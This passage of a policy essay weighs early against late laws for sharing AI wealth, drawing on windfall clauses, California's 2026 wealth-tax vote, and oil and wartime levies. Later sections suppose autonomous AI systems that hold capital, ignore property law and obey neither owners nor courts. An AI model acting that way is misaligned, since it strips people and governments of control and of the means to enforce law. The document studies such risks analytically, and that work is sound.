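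The legal structure does give directors who want to keep the promise some protection. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022. Gadinis explains that directors who thought Musk the wrong owner would still have had to accept so high an offer, which a public benefit corporation is meant to avoid. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. For the fund, that would be when 2% of Anthropic is worth $100 billion and the board has to decide whether to give it away.

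### Triggers in law

A legislature can write a trigger into a statute, and the statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The United States already uses a trigger for unemployment benefits. Under a federal law of 1970, people who have used up their ordinary benefits can receive up to 13 more weeks when unemployment in their state is high. The standard trigger requires that at least 5% of insured workers be claiming benefits and that this rate be at least 120% of its average at the same time of year in the previous two years.

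After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than two years earlier. States were about to fail the second condition and lose the extra weeks of benefits while jobs were still scarce, so in December 2010 Congress let them compare with three years earlier instead. A trigger like this would work badly for lasting job losses from AI, because mass unemployment would stop meeting the condition after a few years. The ordinary unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so a law could instead use the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job.

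A fall in the labour share could trigger a tax increase. Suppose a law raises the tax on capital income by one percentage point for every point the labour share falls below 50%. In the invented economy introduced earlier, where the labour share falls to 20% and capital income reaches 240, the rate would rise from 15% to 45%. Revenue from capital would be 108 instead of 36, without a new vote.

Whether a trigger is met would depend heavily on the statistic it uses. In 2026, a 50% trigger would already have been met if it followed American employees' share of gross domestic income, but not if it followed labour's share of business output outside farming. Either trigger might also be met for reasons that have little to do with AI, since the decline in labour's share began in 2001. That is only a small problem if the aim is to support people who live on wages, because they need the money whatever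 caused the decline. But companies that own no AI would object to paying for that support.

A dormant tax is easier to pass than one that takes effect at once, but it has fewer defenders because nobody has received money from it yet. The owners would have the strongest reason to seek repeal just before the trigger was met, when they expected to owe the tax soon and the public had still received nothing. A small payment from the start, like the 1% band in the Windfall Clause, would give some people a reason to defend the law.

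### Insurance against automation

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a market version of the same idea. People who live on their wages could insure themselves by buying assets that pay out only if automation takes most jobs.

One way to create such an asset is to split an existing one. Suppose a bank holds a $100 share in a fund that tracks the whole stock market and sells two tickets to it. The first ticket gives its owner the share if fewer than 30% of adults have jobs by 2040, and the second gives its owner the share otherwise. If traders put the chance of such job losses at 10% and expect the share to be worth about the same either way, the first ticket sells for about $10. It sells for more if they expect share prices to rise sharply once machines do most of the work.

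The tickets don't depend on a company's future goodwill, because the bank already holds the share. They also don't require people to agree about the future of AI. Someone who thinks mass automation won't happen can buy the share and sell the first ticket for what they would see as free money.

Tickets would be a limited way of sharing wealth, though, because workers would have to buy them out of their present wages, and the poorest, who need the protection most, could afford the fewest. A government could buy tickets for everybody, but it would have to raise taxes or borrow to do so, and the policy would then be another law passed before transformative AI.

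### Hidden profits and late triggers

Companies already move profits to avoid tax, and a windfall would give them a much stronger reason to. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the simplest ways to avoid paying wouldn't work. Their contract would count the profits of a company's subsidiaries wherever they earned them, so moving money to one in a tax haven wouldn't help. Paying the profits out to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company has to provide for its debts before it pays dividends.

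They also consider a company that sells its AI to another company that hasn't signed. The price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it under the clause. This works if the sale happens after everyone knows what the AI is worth. Years earlier, a company might sell a promising research division for $100 billion, below the first threshold, and owe nothing. The buyer could then earn trillions with no obligation to share them. Since the division is worth more to a buyer who hasn't signed, the two sides could agree on a price that left both better off. A tax that covered every company would close this gap.

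Exempting later investors would open another loophole. The *FHI Report* discusses a version in which the clause applies only to shares that exist when the company signs, so that new investors aren't put off. A start-up could sign, issue new shares for years until the original ones made up 1% of the company, and then buy those back.

Ordinary accounting can also hide a windfall even when nobody cheats. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, despite positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. As in the third quarter, the loss came from the rising value of its convertible notes. Under the Windfall Clause, which uses income before tax, Anthropic would have shown a loss while its investors were becoming much richer.

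A profit trigger can take effect late, partly because shares can make their owners immensely rich before the company earns anything. By the time its profits reached 1% of world output, the owners might have had years to use that wealth in politics. Huang and Manning similarly criticize the clause for sharing income only after ownership has become concentrated. A trigger based on market value would respond sooner, but it would sometimes respond to a bubble.

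### When a signatory no longer wants to pay

OpenAI's history is a partial test of whether these promises last. In 2019, it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess to go to its nonprofit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this cap as a precedent for their clause. In October 2025, when it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

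The nonprofit also gained from this change, because its shares are valuable even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But the old limit would have mattered most if the gains were enormous, and OpenAI removed it when such gains had become easier to imagine. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain over the terms because a charity was involved, but there might be no one with that power to protect a promise made by an ordinary company.

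A company can reduce its later temptation to break the commitment by handing over the asset when it signs. The defender of the clause in the *FHI Report* discussion came to prefer this approach after the proposal was published. The company would issue a special class of shares that rank behind all others and are worth very little unless its profits become extraordinary, and an independent trust would hold them from the start. To escape the commitment years later, the company would have to take property that already belonged to the trust, rather than merely miss a payment, and the trust could ask a court to stop it. This protection depends on the court's power over a company that might by then earn several percent of world output.

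## Whether governments could still collect after power has concentrated

A government can collect from AI's owners only while it is stronger than they are. It could lose that advantage if the owners came to control lawmakers, if the government no longer needed its citizens and stopped serving them, or if AI systems rather than people held the wealth. Much of the disagreement about when to pass a sharing law comes from different views of how likely these outcomes are.

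A late law can still be worth something even if owners have a lot of influence. In the invented economy from earlier, an extra point of capital tax was worth more after the change unless the chance of enforcing it fell below a sixth of its old level. Evidence that money buys some influence doesn't show that the chance would fall that far.

### Whose preferences become American policy

The best-known attempt to measure this influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page. They took 1,779 questions from national opinion polls between 1981 and 2002, each about whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they call affluent. They also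 counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

The views of middle-income Americans predict policy to some extent on their own, but hardly at all once the statistical model also includes the affluent and interest groups. The government adopts about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people support, and 45% of those that four in five support. Across the same range of support among middle-income people, the adoption rate stays near 30%. Proposals that both the affluent and interest groups oppose succeed least often, and most of these are tax increases.

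Critics think the data can't support such a strong conclusion because the two income groups usually want the same things. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that the method greatly underestimates the influence of middle-income people, and that they got their way about as often as the affluent even when the two groups disagreed. Gilens and Page published a reply that concentrates on Bashir's simulation. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those.

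Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, accepts that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but thinks this is largely because richer people want them too. If so, those past successes are weak evidence that ordinary people could get a tax on AI's owners, since the two groups would probably disagree about it.

The study also provides little evidence about billionaires. Its affluent respondents had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page expect the truly rich to have more influence, but they had no direct measure of it. The three groups' views together explain only about 7% of the variation in whether a policy passed.

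Even at face value, the results don't make a late law hopeless. A fall from 45% to 18% leaves the chance of passing at 40% of its former level. In the invented economy, the late law would be worth less than the same tax before the change only if that chance fell below a sixth of its former level. Owners would need much more control than Gilens and Page found to reduce it that far.

### California's billionaire tax

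In 2026, California voted on a capital levy. Proposition 40 would have taken 5% of the worldwide wealth of people who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 and had at least $1.1 billion, with a lower rate for those with between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. It exempted directly owned real estate and most pensions, and taxpayers could have spread the payments over five years.

A health workers' union proposed the tax to replace funding lost to federal cuts in health care for poor people. Much of the wealth came from AI, though the tax wasn't designed as an AI law. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate in *California Billionaires* that the wealth of the state's billionaires rose from $843 billion at the end of 2022 to $2.06 trillion three years later, and attribute the increase to the AI boom. Saez advised the measure's designers without pay.

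The tax reached the November ballot after Governor Gavin Newsom and the union failed to agree on a deal to withdraw it (Time, 2026). The union had offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1.

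The billionaires' $378 million was only about 0.4% of the $100 billion that supporters expected the tax to raise. Someone with $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, so giving $100 million to the campaign would have cost them just 1% of their tax bill. If AI made such fortunes ten times larger, it would be worth spending ten times as much to fight a tax at the same rate.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which tech billionaires had put on the ballot in response. It bans new state taxes on owning financial assets and limits retroactive taxes (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 42*, 2026). Many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked the way Proposition 40 was written. These leaders now can't pass a better asset tax either, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang point out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026).

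Owners thus gained the advantage of acting early. The legislature can't override Proposition 42, so supporters of a late levy in California would have to win another statewide vote just to make one legal. The ban doesn't bind Congress, which could still impose a federal tax if the federal constitution allowed it.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Newsom and the California Teachers Association also opposed the tax, arguing that a single payment wouldn't solve the state's budget problems. Billionaires were divided too, with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, taking the opposite side from Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

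The same voters indefinitely extended higher tax rates on individual incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Washington State voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for people with high incomes. Campaigns spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures. These results could mean that campaign spending decided the California vote, or that voters are more willing to tax income than assets.

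A state that taxes high incomes but not assets could leave most of a new AI fortune untaxed for as long as its owner kept the shares. Boll and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of California billionaires' wealth consists of gains on assets they haven't sold, which the income tax doesn't cover.

The government would have little trouble finding much of this wealth. About 65% of it is in large holdings of publicly traded shares, which owners have to report to the federal regulator and which the market values every day. The main obstacle to taxing fortunes like these is political.

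### Whether the billionaires left

Proposition 40 applied to people who lived in California ten months before the vote, so nobody could escape it by leaving during the campaign. But the union filed the proposal in October 2025, which gave billionaires a few weeks to leave before the deadline. Six of them, with a combined $536 billion, publicly did so, according to the Hoover Institution.

In *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, Jaros and Rauh (2026) calculate that confirmed departures removed 28.6% of the tax base. They also allow for the risk that courts would strike the tax down, and expect it to raise about $30 billion instead of $100 billion. After subtracting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, they estimate that the state would lose $38.9 billion overall in present value.

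Boll and colleagues doubt that many owners managed to leave in time. To stop being California residents, people must give up most of their personal and business ties to the state, and announcing a move or buying a house in Florida isn't enough. Lin (2026) reports in *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall* that the tax's designers think Brin, for example, probably still counted as a resident. Voters rejected the tax, so no court will have to decide who would have owed it.

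The larger disagreement is about how long people would stay away. Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay about 0.2% of their wealth in state income tax each year. If they all left, it would take 25 years for the lost income tax to equal a 5% levy. They also think it makes no sense to assume that people would leave permanently because of a one-time tax.

But owners have to believe the tax will apply only once, which is the time-consistency problem again. Boll and colleagues accept that passing the tax would have made further wealth taxes more likely. The union lost but plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund health care. An owner who expects repeated attempts has a reason to leave and not come back.

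These departures are weak evidence about a national law. A billionaire can escape a California tax by moving to Nevada, but the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The episode suggests that a state levy should apply to people who lived in the state before the levy was proposed, rather than a few weeks afterwards. Proposition 42 now makes that harder in California by barring new state taxes that apply retroactively to a taxpayer's earlier status, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42*.

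### Why elites once shared power

California's billionaires needed to persuade voters because voters could still tax them. Poorer people gained that power in the nineteenth century, when the rich men who controlled Western parliaments gave them the vote, even though they were likely to use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this to prevent revolution.

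The rich could have kept the vote to themselves and paid the poor to stay calm. But a crowd threatens the government only in some years, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war, and the poor know that the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

Suppose a revolt would gain workers 20 a year every year after it. The rich can pay workers at most 50 in a year when revolt is possible, and will pay nothing in other years. If revolt is possible every second year, the payments average 25 a year, and workers do better by accepting them. If it is possible only once in ten years, the payments average 5, and workers would rather revolt. To prevent this, the rich have to offer something lasting, and the vote is lasting because it lets workers set taxes even in years when they can't revolt.

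In this theory, a rare threat is more likely than a frequent one to produce democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, built a welfare state before it had full democracy. They also cite Britain's 1832 reform, which followed serious unrest. The prime minister, Earl Grey, openly defended it as a way to avoid revolution.

Other historians and economists doubt that elites extended the vote mainly out of fear of revolt. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that many in the British elite wanted more voters so that politicians would spend on sewers and other public goods instead of favours for supporters. If they are right, democracy depends less on the threat of revolt, so losing that threat would be less dangerous.

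If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people who live on wages should demand a lasting share of AI's gains while they can still strike. Once AI does their work, they may never be able to threaten anybody again. An early sharing law could then turn their temporary bargaining power into a lasting claim, as the vote did in the nineteenth century.

However, the vote protects people only if the rich can't take it away. In the 2000 model they can't, but in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson allow the rich to overthrow a democracy that taxes them too heavily. An early law would be vulnerable in the same way, and a very high tax could encourage a coup that would end it.

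Governments have often failed to use force against their citizens because other citizens refused to help. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new government, but a general strike and uncooperative officials ended the coup within days. In Petrograd in 1917, the tsar sent soldiers to put down protests, but the soldiers joined the protesters. If AI ran the offices, power stations and weapons, whoever controlled the AI might not need anyone's cooperation.

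In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders, especially when they work for governments. An AI accountant designed this way could refuse to hide a client's profits from the tax office. Governments would then have a better chance of collecting under a late law, as long as the owners couldn't retrain the AI or replace it with a more obedient model. These safeguards would do little against owners who changed the law first.

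### What oil money does to democracy

Oil-rich governments are the closest existing comparison, because they can earn large sums while employing few people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences.

Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without moving many people into the industrial and service jobs that often strengthen demands for democracy.

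Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries can confuse the effects of oil with older differences between them. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing dependence on resources made countries less democratic. Some of their results suggested that it made them more democratic.

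Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the effect began only around the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil from foreign companies. Before then, much of the profit went abroad. Looking at the later period separately, they found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it limits the effect to one period.

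If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from a government having income that doesn't depend on taxes. This is a problem for supporters of public ownership, because a government whose whole budget came from a public fund would also no longer depend on taxpayers. It might be safer to pay the fund's returns directly to citizens and require the government to tax some of the money back. Citizens would then see how much the government took, although a ruler with enough power could still stop the payments.

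There is much better evidence on whether oil keeps dictators in power than on whether it destroys an established democracy. Norway, Britain and Canada all remained democratic after finding large amounts of oil. Citizens can also still receive something after losing democracy. Ross argues that people in oil states tolerate their rulers partly because of low taxes and generous spending. But the ruler decides how much those citizens get, and a ruler with no fear of revolt might give less.

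### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from government to the economy and culture. It argues that these systems serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose their influence without any coup or AI rebellion.

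Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control through a series of steps that might each look reasonable. A company that replaces its managers with AI makes better decisions, so its competitors do the same. A government uses AI to write regulations because AI is faster. Companies with growing profits pay for lobbying and media that make further automation seem normal. A democratic government might notice the problem and still hesitate to act for fear of falling behind other countries.

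Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil and argue that companies and governments will invest less in people once they no longer need people's work. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to pay for schools, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax. But if its revenue comes from data centres, it gains more by building power stations. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then more senior ones, so young people would lose bargaining power before their managers did.

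Their remedy is to prevent AI disasters without concentrating control in a few hands, to spread AI tools that make individuals more capable, and to strengthen democratic institutions. They argue that a basic income alone would leave people in a weak position, dependent on a government that gained nothing from paying them. The citizens' "kill switch" that Trammell and Ho describe is a more extreme response to the same problem.

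Both works argue from incentives, and neither estimates how likely its conclusion is to be right. The main reason to doubt them is that politicians who want to be reelected have a reason to promise money to voters, whether or not those voters produce anything. The support that rich countries give the elderly, which Trammell and Ho cite, is only partly reassuring, because today's pensioners have working children, and workers who expect to retire also vote to protect pensions. Nobody has observed a democracy in which almost everyone lived on payments from a few companies or from the state.

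If people lost influence slowly, they would at least have time to act. If wages began to disappear while elections still worked, voters could pass a sharing law during the transition. Waiting would fail only if people lost political power before they noticed they were losing income, or if they noticed but could not agree on a response before losing that power.

### When AI systems hold the wealth

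Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems, rather than humans, control part of the capital and keep the income from it. This could happen gradually if people put AI systems in charge of managing companies and then lost the ability to overrule the systems.

In the invented economy after AI arrives, capital income is 240, and a 15% tax raises 36. If AI systems hold three-quarters of the capital and the government can tax only people, the tax base falls to 60 and revenue to 9. If the government can also tax the AI systems, it still collects 36, regardless of who keeps the remaining income.

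Growiec and colleagues point out that income going to autonomous AI affects inequality among a country's people in the same way as income going to foreigners. Either way, the money leaves the population. The two cases differ in how easily a government can collect tax. A foreign company relies on local courts and police to protect its data centre, so the government can demand a tax in return. An AI system that controlled the data centre, its power supply and its security might not need that protection.

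In a worse scenario, AI systems would pursue goals that conflict with people's and ignore property law. Growiec and colleagues limit their policy conclusions to a world with human-aligned AI, roughly AI that acts in people's interests. Without it, even universal basic capital would fail. A citizen might hold legal title to a thousandth of a robot factory, but the title would be worthless if the machines ignored it and nobody could enforce it.

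An AI system that obeyed neither its owners nor the courts could make both early and late laws unenforceable. A fund that had owned half of every AI company since 2026 would then be no better able to collect than a legislature that had waited. Passing a law early helps mainly against owners who would like to repeal it but still obey the courts.

### Whether keeping control of AI should come first

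The strongest argument for putting control first is that every sharing law depends on it. If people lose control of AI, they will have almost no chance of enforcing such a law. They could also lose their lives or their freedom, which no amount of revenue could replace. On this view, researchers and politicians should first make sure that AI stays under human control and divide the gains later, especially since the gains will be larger by then.

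If revenue is the only goal, extra effort is not always best spent on keeping control of AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people keep control and, if they do, a 50% chance that the government can tax AI's owners. The overall chance of collecting is 40%. Raising the chance of control by ten percentage points would bring it to 45%, while raising the chance of taxation by the same amount would bring it to 48%. Raising the chance of taxation does more because it is the lower of the two. If people had only a 30% chance of keeping control, raising that chance would do more.

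This comparison counts only the revenue people would lose if AI escaped control, so it understates the value of preventing that. But work on control and work on sharing don't always compete, since a tax economist can't easily become an AI safety researcher. The two kinds of work compete more directly for legislators' attention, because a bill to create a public fund might delay a bill to require safety tests.

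Supporters of sharing laws can reply that keeping control of AI determines whether people can benefit from it, but not which people. If AI reliably obeyed a few owners, everyone else could still end up poor and powerless. Sharing laws therefore matter whenever people keep control of AI, even if technical safety work succeeds completely.

The two goals also overlap while AI is taking over people's work. To collect a tax on compute, a government has to know who owns the chips and where they are, and it could use the same records to enforce limits on dangerous training runs. A windfall clause can make companies less eager to race, as in the model by Bova and colleagues. Kulveit and colleagues include taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI systems owning assets among their remedies, because they see keeping people economically important as part of keeping control.

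A badly designed sharing law could make AI harder to control, because a government that received a large part of its budget from AI profits might hesitate to stop a dangerous project. Something similar happened with tobacco in 2003. After an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond, the company warned that it might be unable to make its next payments to American states under a legal settlement, and dozens of states supported its request for a smaller bond.

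The permits in *AI 2040* might reduce this conflict. A tax on AI profits usually raises less money if the government slows the industry. But when the government cuts the number of permits, the price of each one rises, and total revenue rises too if companies need them badly enough. The government could then restrict AI without losing the money it needs to support its citizens.

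## What oil, war and privatisation windfalls show about timing

Governments have collected large windfalls before, some under rules they had written years earlier and others through taxes they passed after the owners had the money.

| Case | When the government made the rule | When the gains came | Who held power | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian oil | Ownership 1963, special tax 1975, fund 1990 | From 1971 | A state that owned the oil | A fund worth about $900 billion by 2014 |
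| Alaskan oil | Saving rule 1976 | Lease sale 1969, main flow from 1977 | A state that owned the land | A fund worth over $80 billion by 2021 |
| British oil | Taxes changed many times | From the 1970s | A state that owned the oil | Tax revenue, but no national fund |
| British utilities | 1997 | In the years after privatisation | A newly elected government | £5.2 billion |
| French wartime wealth | 1945 | Before and during the war | A new government after liberation | Bills equal to 12% of a year's national income, much reduced by inflation |
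| Japanese wealth | 1946–47 | Before and during the war | American occupiers | Over 10% of a year's national income |
| West German wealth | 1952 | Before the 1948 currency reform | An elected parliament | Bills equal to about 60% of a year's national income, payable until 1979 |

### Norway claimed its oil before anyone found it

In 1958, Norway's geological survey told the foreign ministry that it could discount the chance of finding oil off the coast. A large gas discovery in the Netherlands changed people's minds the next year. In October 1962, the American company Phillips Petroleum offered Norway $160,000 a month to explore its part of the North Sea. The government saw this as an attempt to get exclusive rights and refused to give one company the whole shelf. In May 1963, it proclaimed sovereignty over the continental shelf, and a new act made all natural resources there state property,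 according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Norway's petroleum history*.

Because the law came before any company owned Norwegian oil, it took nothing from anybody. It didn't scare off investors either, and the government awarded 22 licences in 1965. The first well was dry. Equinor Industriminne's *An active state* recounts that by the spring of 1969, several companies were closing their offices and sending people home. Phillips reported the giant Ekofisk field just before Christmas that year, and production began in June 1971.

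Norway raised its share as the value of the oil became clearer. In 1972 it founded a state oil company, Statoil, and established the principle that the state would own half of every production licence. In 1975, after oil prices had jumped, it added a special tax on petroleum profits. Norway passed this tax four years after production began, and the companies stayed and paid it, as the obsolescing bargain would predict.

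Parliament created the national savings fund later still, in 1990, and the fund's balance stayed at zero for the first five years, according to the blogger heltaher in *The Nordic Exception*. Although the fund missed the early revenue, Norway still had plenty to save because its oil fields kept producing for decades.

Ownership was the only part of Norway's oil policy that would have been hard to postpone. If Norway had accepted Phillips's offer, it would have received about $1.9 million a year, and a later government would have had to buy back the rights, seize them or tax a company that could cite its contract in objection. Because the state already owned the oil, its later decisions were about how much to charge companies for access.

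### Alaska learned to save after spending its first windfall

In 1968, companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay, on land owned by the state of Alaska. The following year the state auctioned drilling rights there for $900 million. It had no rule requiring it to save any of the money. Some people suggested saving part or all of it, but the state spent it over the next few years on construction and programmes such as student loans, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*.

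The legislator Terry Gardiner wrote in a letter to newspapers that by April 1975 people all over the state were asking what had happened to the $900 million. Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan policy forum, says this question was a key reason the public came to support saving. In November 1976, voters amended the state constitution by 75,588 to 38,518. The amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties, lease payments and similar mineral income into a permanent fund, whose principal it can invest but not spend.

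The new fund's first deposit, in February 1977, was only $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Stewardship for Generations*. The pipeline that would carry the oil to market opened a few months later. By 2021, the fund held more than $80 billion (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *The Alaska Permanent Fund*, 2021). It now supplies more than half of the revenue the state can spend as it likes.

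Voters agreed to save money that hadn't arrived yet, so nobody had to give up an existing programme. Legislators were less willing to save revenue they expected to need themselves. *The Permanent Fund at 50*, by the Alaskan journalist Cole, reports that the state senate left oil taxes out of the saving rule, with only one senator voting to include them. Another senator, Jay Kerttula, thought people wanted to save "it all except for us". The weaker version passed by 18 votes to 1.

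Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the yearly payments to residents. Under the text of the amendment, which the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reproduces, the fund's income goes into the state's general budget unless a law provides otherwise, so the payments depend on ordinary legislation. Someone designing an AI fund to pay its returns to citizens would have to protect the payments too.

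Britain also owned and taxed its offshore oil, but it spent the revenue through ordinary budgets and never built a national fund. It also kept changing the tax. In 1981, it charged oil companies an extra 20% of their gross revenue, then dropped the charge two years later, according to FX Empire's *Factbox-What is a windfall tax and when has Britain used it?*. It introduced another special levy in 2022, when energy prices soared. The government soon raised this levy from 25% to 35%, extended it to 2028 and expected to collect £41.6 billion from oil and gas companies, according to ICAEW's *Banks dodged a windfall tax bullet*. Companies warned that they would invest less.

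Britain now plans to replace these improvised taxes with a permanent one that applies automatically. From April 2030 at the latest, oil and gas companies would pay 35% of any revenue above set thresholds, which would rise with inflation (UK government (2026)). Companies would know the terms before prices rose, which they didn't in 1981 or 2022.

### Taxing the utilities after the fact

In the 1980s and 1990s, Conservative governments sold Britain's state-owned gas, water, electricity and telephone companies. The Labour Party argued that the prices had been too low, and promised a one-off windfall tax. It won the May 1997 election and announced the tax's details in July.

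The tax took 23% of the difference between the price the government had sold a company for and a higher value calculated from the company's profits after the sale. If investors had paid £1 billion for a water company and the calculated value was £1.8 billion, the windfall was £800 million and the tax £184 million. Labour wanted to raise £5.2 billion, including £2.1 billion from electricity companies (Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan*). The Treasury received £2.6 billion in the first year and expected the same in the second, according to Hansard's *Windfall levy*, a record of answers in Parliament. The money paid for a programme to help unemployed people into work.

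The 1997 tax worked about as well as a late law could. It fell on past profits, which the companies could no longer reduce. They also couldn't leave, since their pipes and cables were in the ground, and the UK Parliament's *Finance (No 2) Act 1997* (1997) applied to companies that existed on the day of the budget. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that the 2022 levy would distort companies' behaviour more than a tax on past profits, because it applied to profits they had yet to make. But the £5.2 billion tax was less than 1% of British output in 1997, and a company has much less reason to fight or flee a tax of that size than one meant to replace wages across the economy.

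The tax also missed many of the people who had gained. In *The windfall tax*, the economist Chennells accepts that a tax on past profits is efficient if people believe it won't happen again, but points out that this one fell on the companies rather than directly on the shareholders who had made the windfall. Suppose an investor bought shares from the government for £100 and sold them to a pension fund for £200 two years before the tax. The investor kept the £100 profit, and the pension fund bore part of the tax.

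A late tax on AI companies would have the same problem once early investors had sold their shares. A levy on each person's total wealth would do better, because investors who had sold would still have the money.

### Capital levies after the world wars

Wartime governments could identify a windfall more easily, because they could compare a company's profits with what it had earned before the war. Britain's excess profits duty of 1915 took half of the increase, and later as much as 80%. This method suits an established company whose profits suddenly rise, but it would work badly for an AI developer that had only made losses. A legislature would have to compare the developer's profits with a normal return on its investment instead.

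After the wars, several countries taxed wealth itself through capital levies. The IMF's *Once And For All* (2013) takes a sceptical view of this history, arguing that such levies have almost never raised much because long public debates gave owners time to move their money. It relies on a survey by the economist Barry Eichengreen, who found only one clear success, in Japan after 1945. The American occupiers imposed that tax, so owners couldn't block it in parliament and later Japanese governments weren't blamed for it.

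According to O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, the Japanese levy fell mainly on the richest 2% or 3% of the population and raised more than 10% of national income in the year the government collected it. To stop owners from undervaluing their property, the government could buy any asset at the owner's stated price if it thought that price was too low. An owner who declared a value of 40 million yen for a factory worth 100 million risked having to sell it for 40 million. The same rule could help a government tax shares in a private AI company, which have no market price.

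O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen left out the European levies after the Second World War, many of which raised much more than the earlier ones. The most important counterexample is the West German levy. An elected parliament passed it in 1952 after years of negotiation and set the rate at 50%, so foreign occupation was not essential. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, reports that Belgium's capital levy and two related taxes on wartime gains raised 31% of its 1945 national income, about three-quarters of what the government had hoped for.

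Most of these countries taxed wealth as it stood on an earlier date, so moving money after the announcement didn't reduce the bill. Belgium went back a year and West Germany four years, to the day of its currency reform. Currency reforms also helped with valuation, and capital controls made it harder to take money abroad. Brassac, following an earlier survey by the economist Peter Robson, names the monetary reforms, the capital controls and generally lower inflation as the main reasons these levies worked better than those of the 1920s. Most rich countries have since given up capital controls, so a government that wanted to copy these levies would have to restore the controls or find a substitute.

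France's levy of August 1945 covered most private wealth but brought in little. It took up to 20% of people's wealth and up to 100% of what they had gained during the war. About 2.4 million households filed returns, covering roughly 85% of all private wealth. The bills came to around 12% of national income, but owners could pay the main part in four yearly instalments while prices rose by about 50% a year. At that rate, four equal payments totalling 100 francs were worth only 60 francs at first-year prices. Receipts fell from 2.1% of national income in 1946 to 0.3% in 1948.

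Very fast growth would cause a similar problem even without inflation. If AI made an economy grow by 30% a year, a fixed instalment worth 1% of national income at first would be worth 0.07% ten years later. The West German levy shrank in this way over a longer period, from an average of 2.2% of national income a year in the 1950s to 0.3% in the 1970s. A government can avoid the problem by taking payment in shares, which gain value as companies grow. Companies paid just over half of their part of the French levy in shares, and the state set up an investment company to manage them.

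Wartime gains were harder to tax than wealth. The French tax on them had a top rate of 100%, but after deductions it took only about 9% of declared gains, and Brassac has no doubt that many gains escaped altogether. But the Netherlands made taxpayers prove that their gains were legitimate or pay 90%, and its tax on gains brought in about two-thirds of the revenue from its levies. Large shareholdings in AI companies are easier to trace than the gains of black-market traders in 1945, who had kept few records.

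### Why the rich paid more after mass wars

Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass mobilisation for war led to heavy taxes on the rich. The more familiar explanation is that poor people got the vote and used it to tax the rich.

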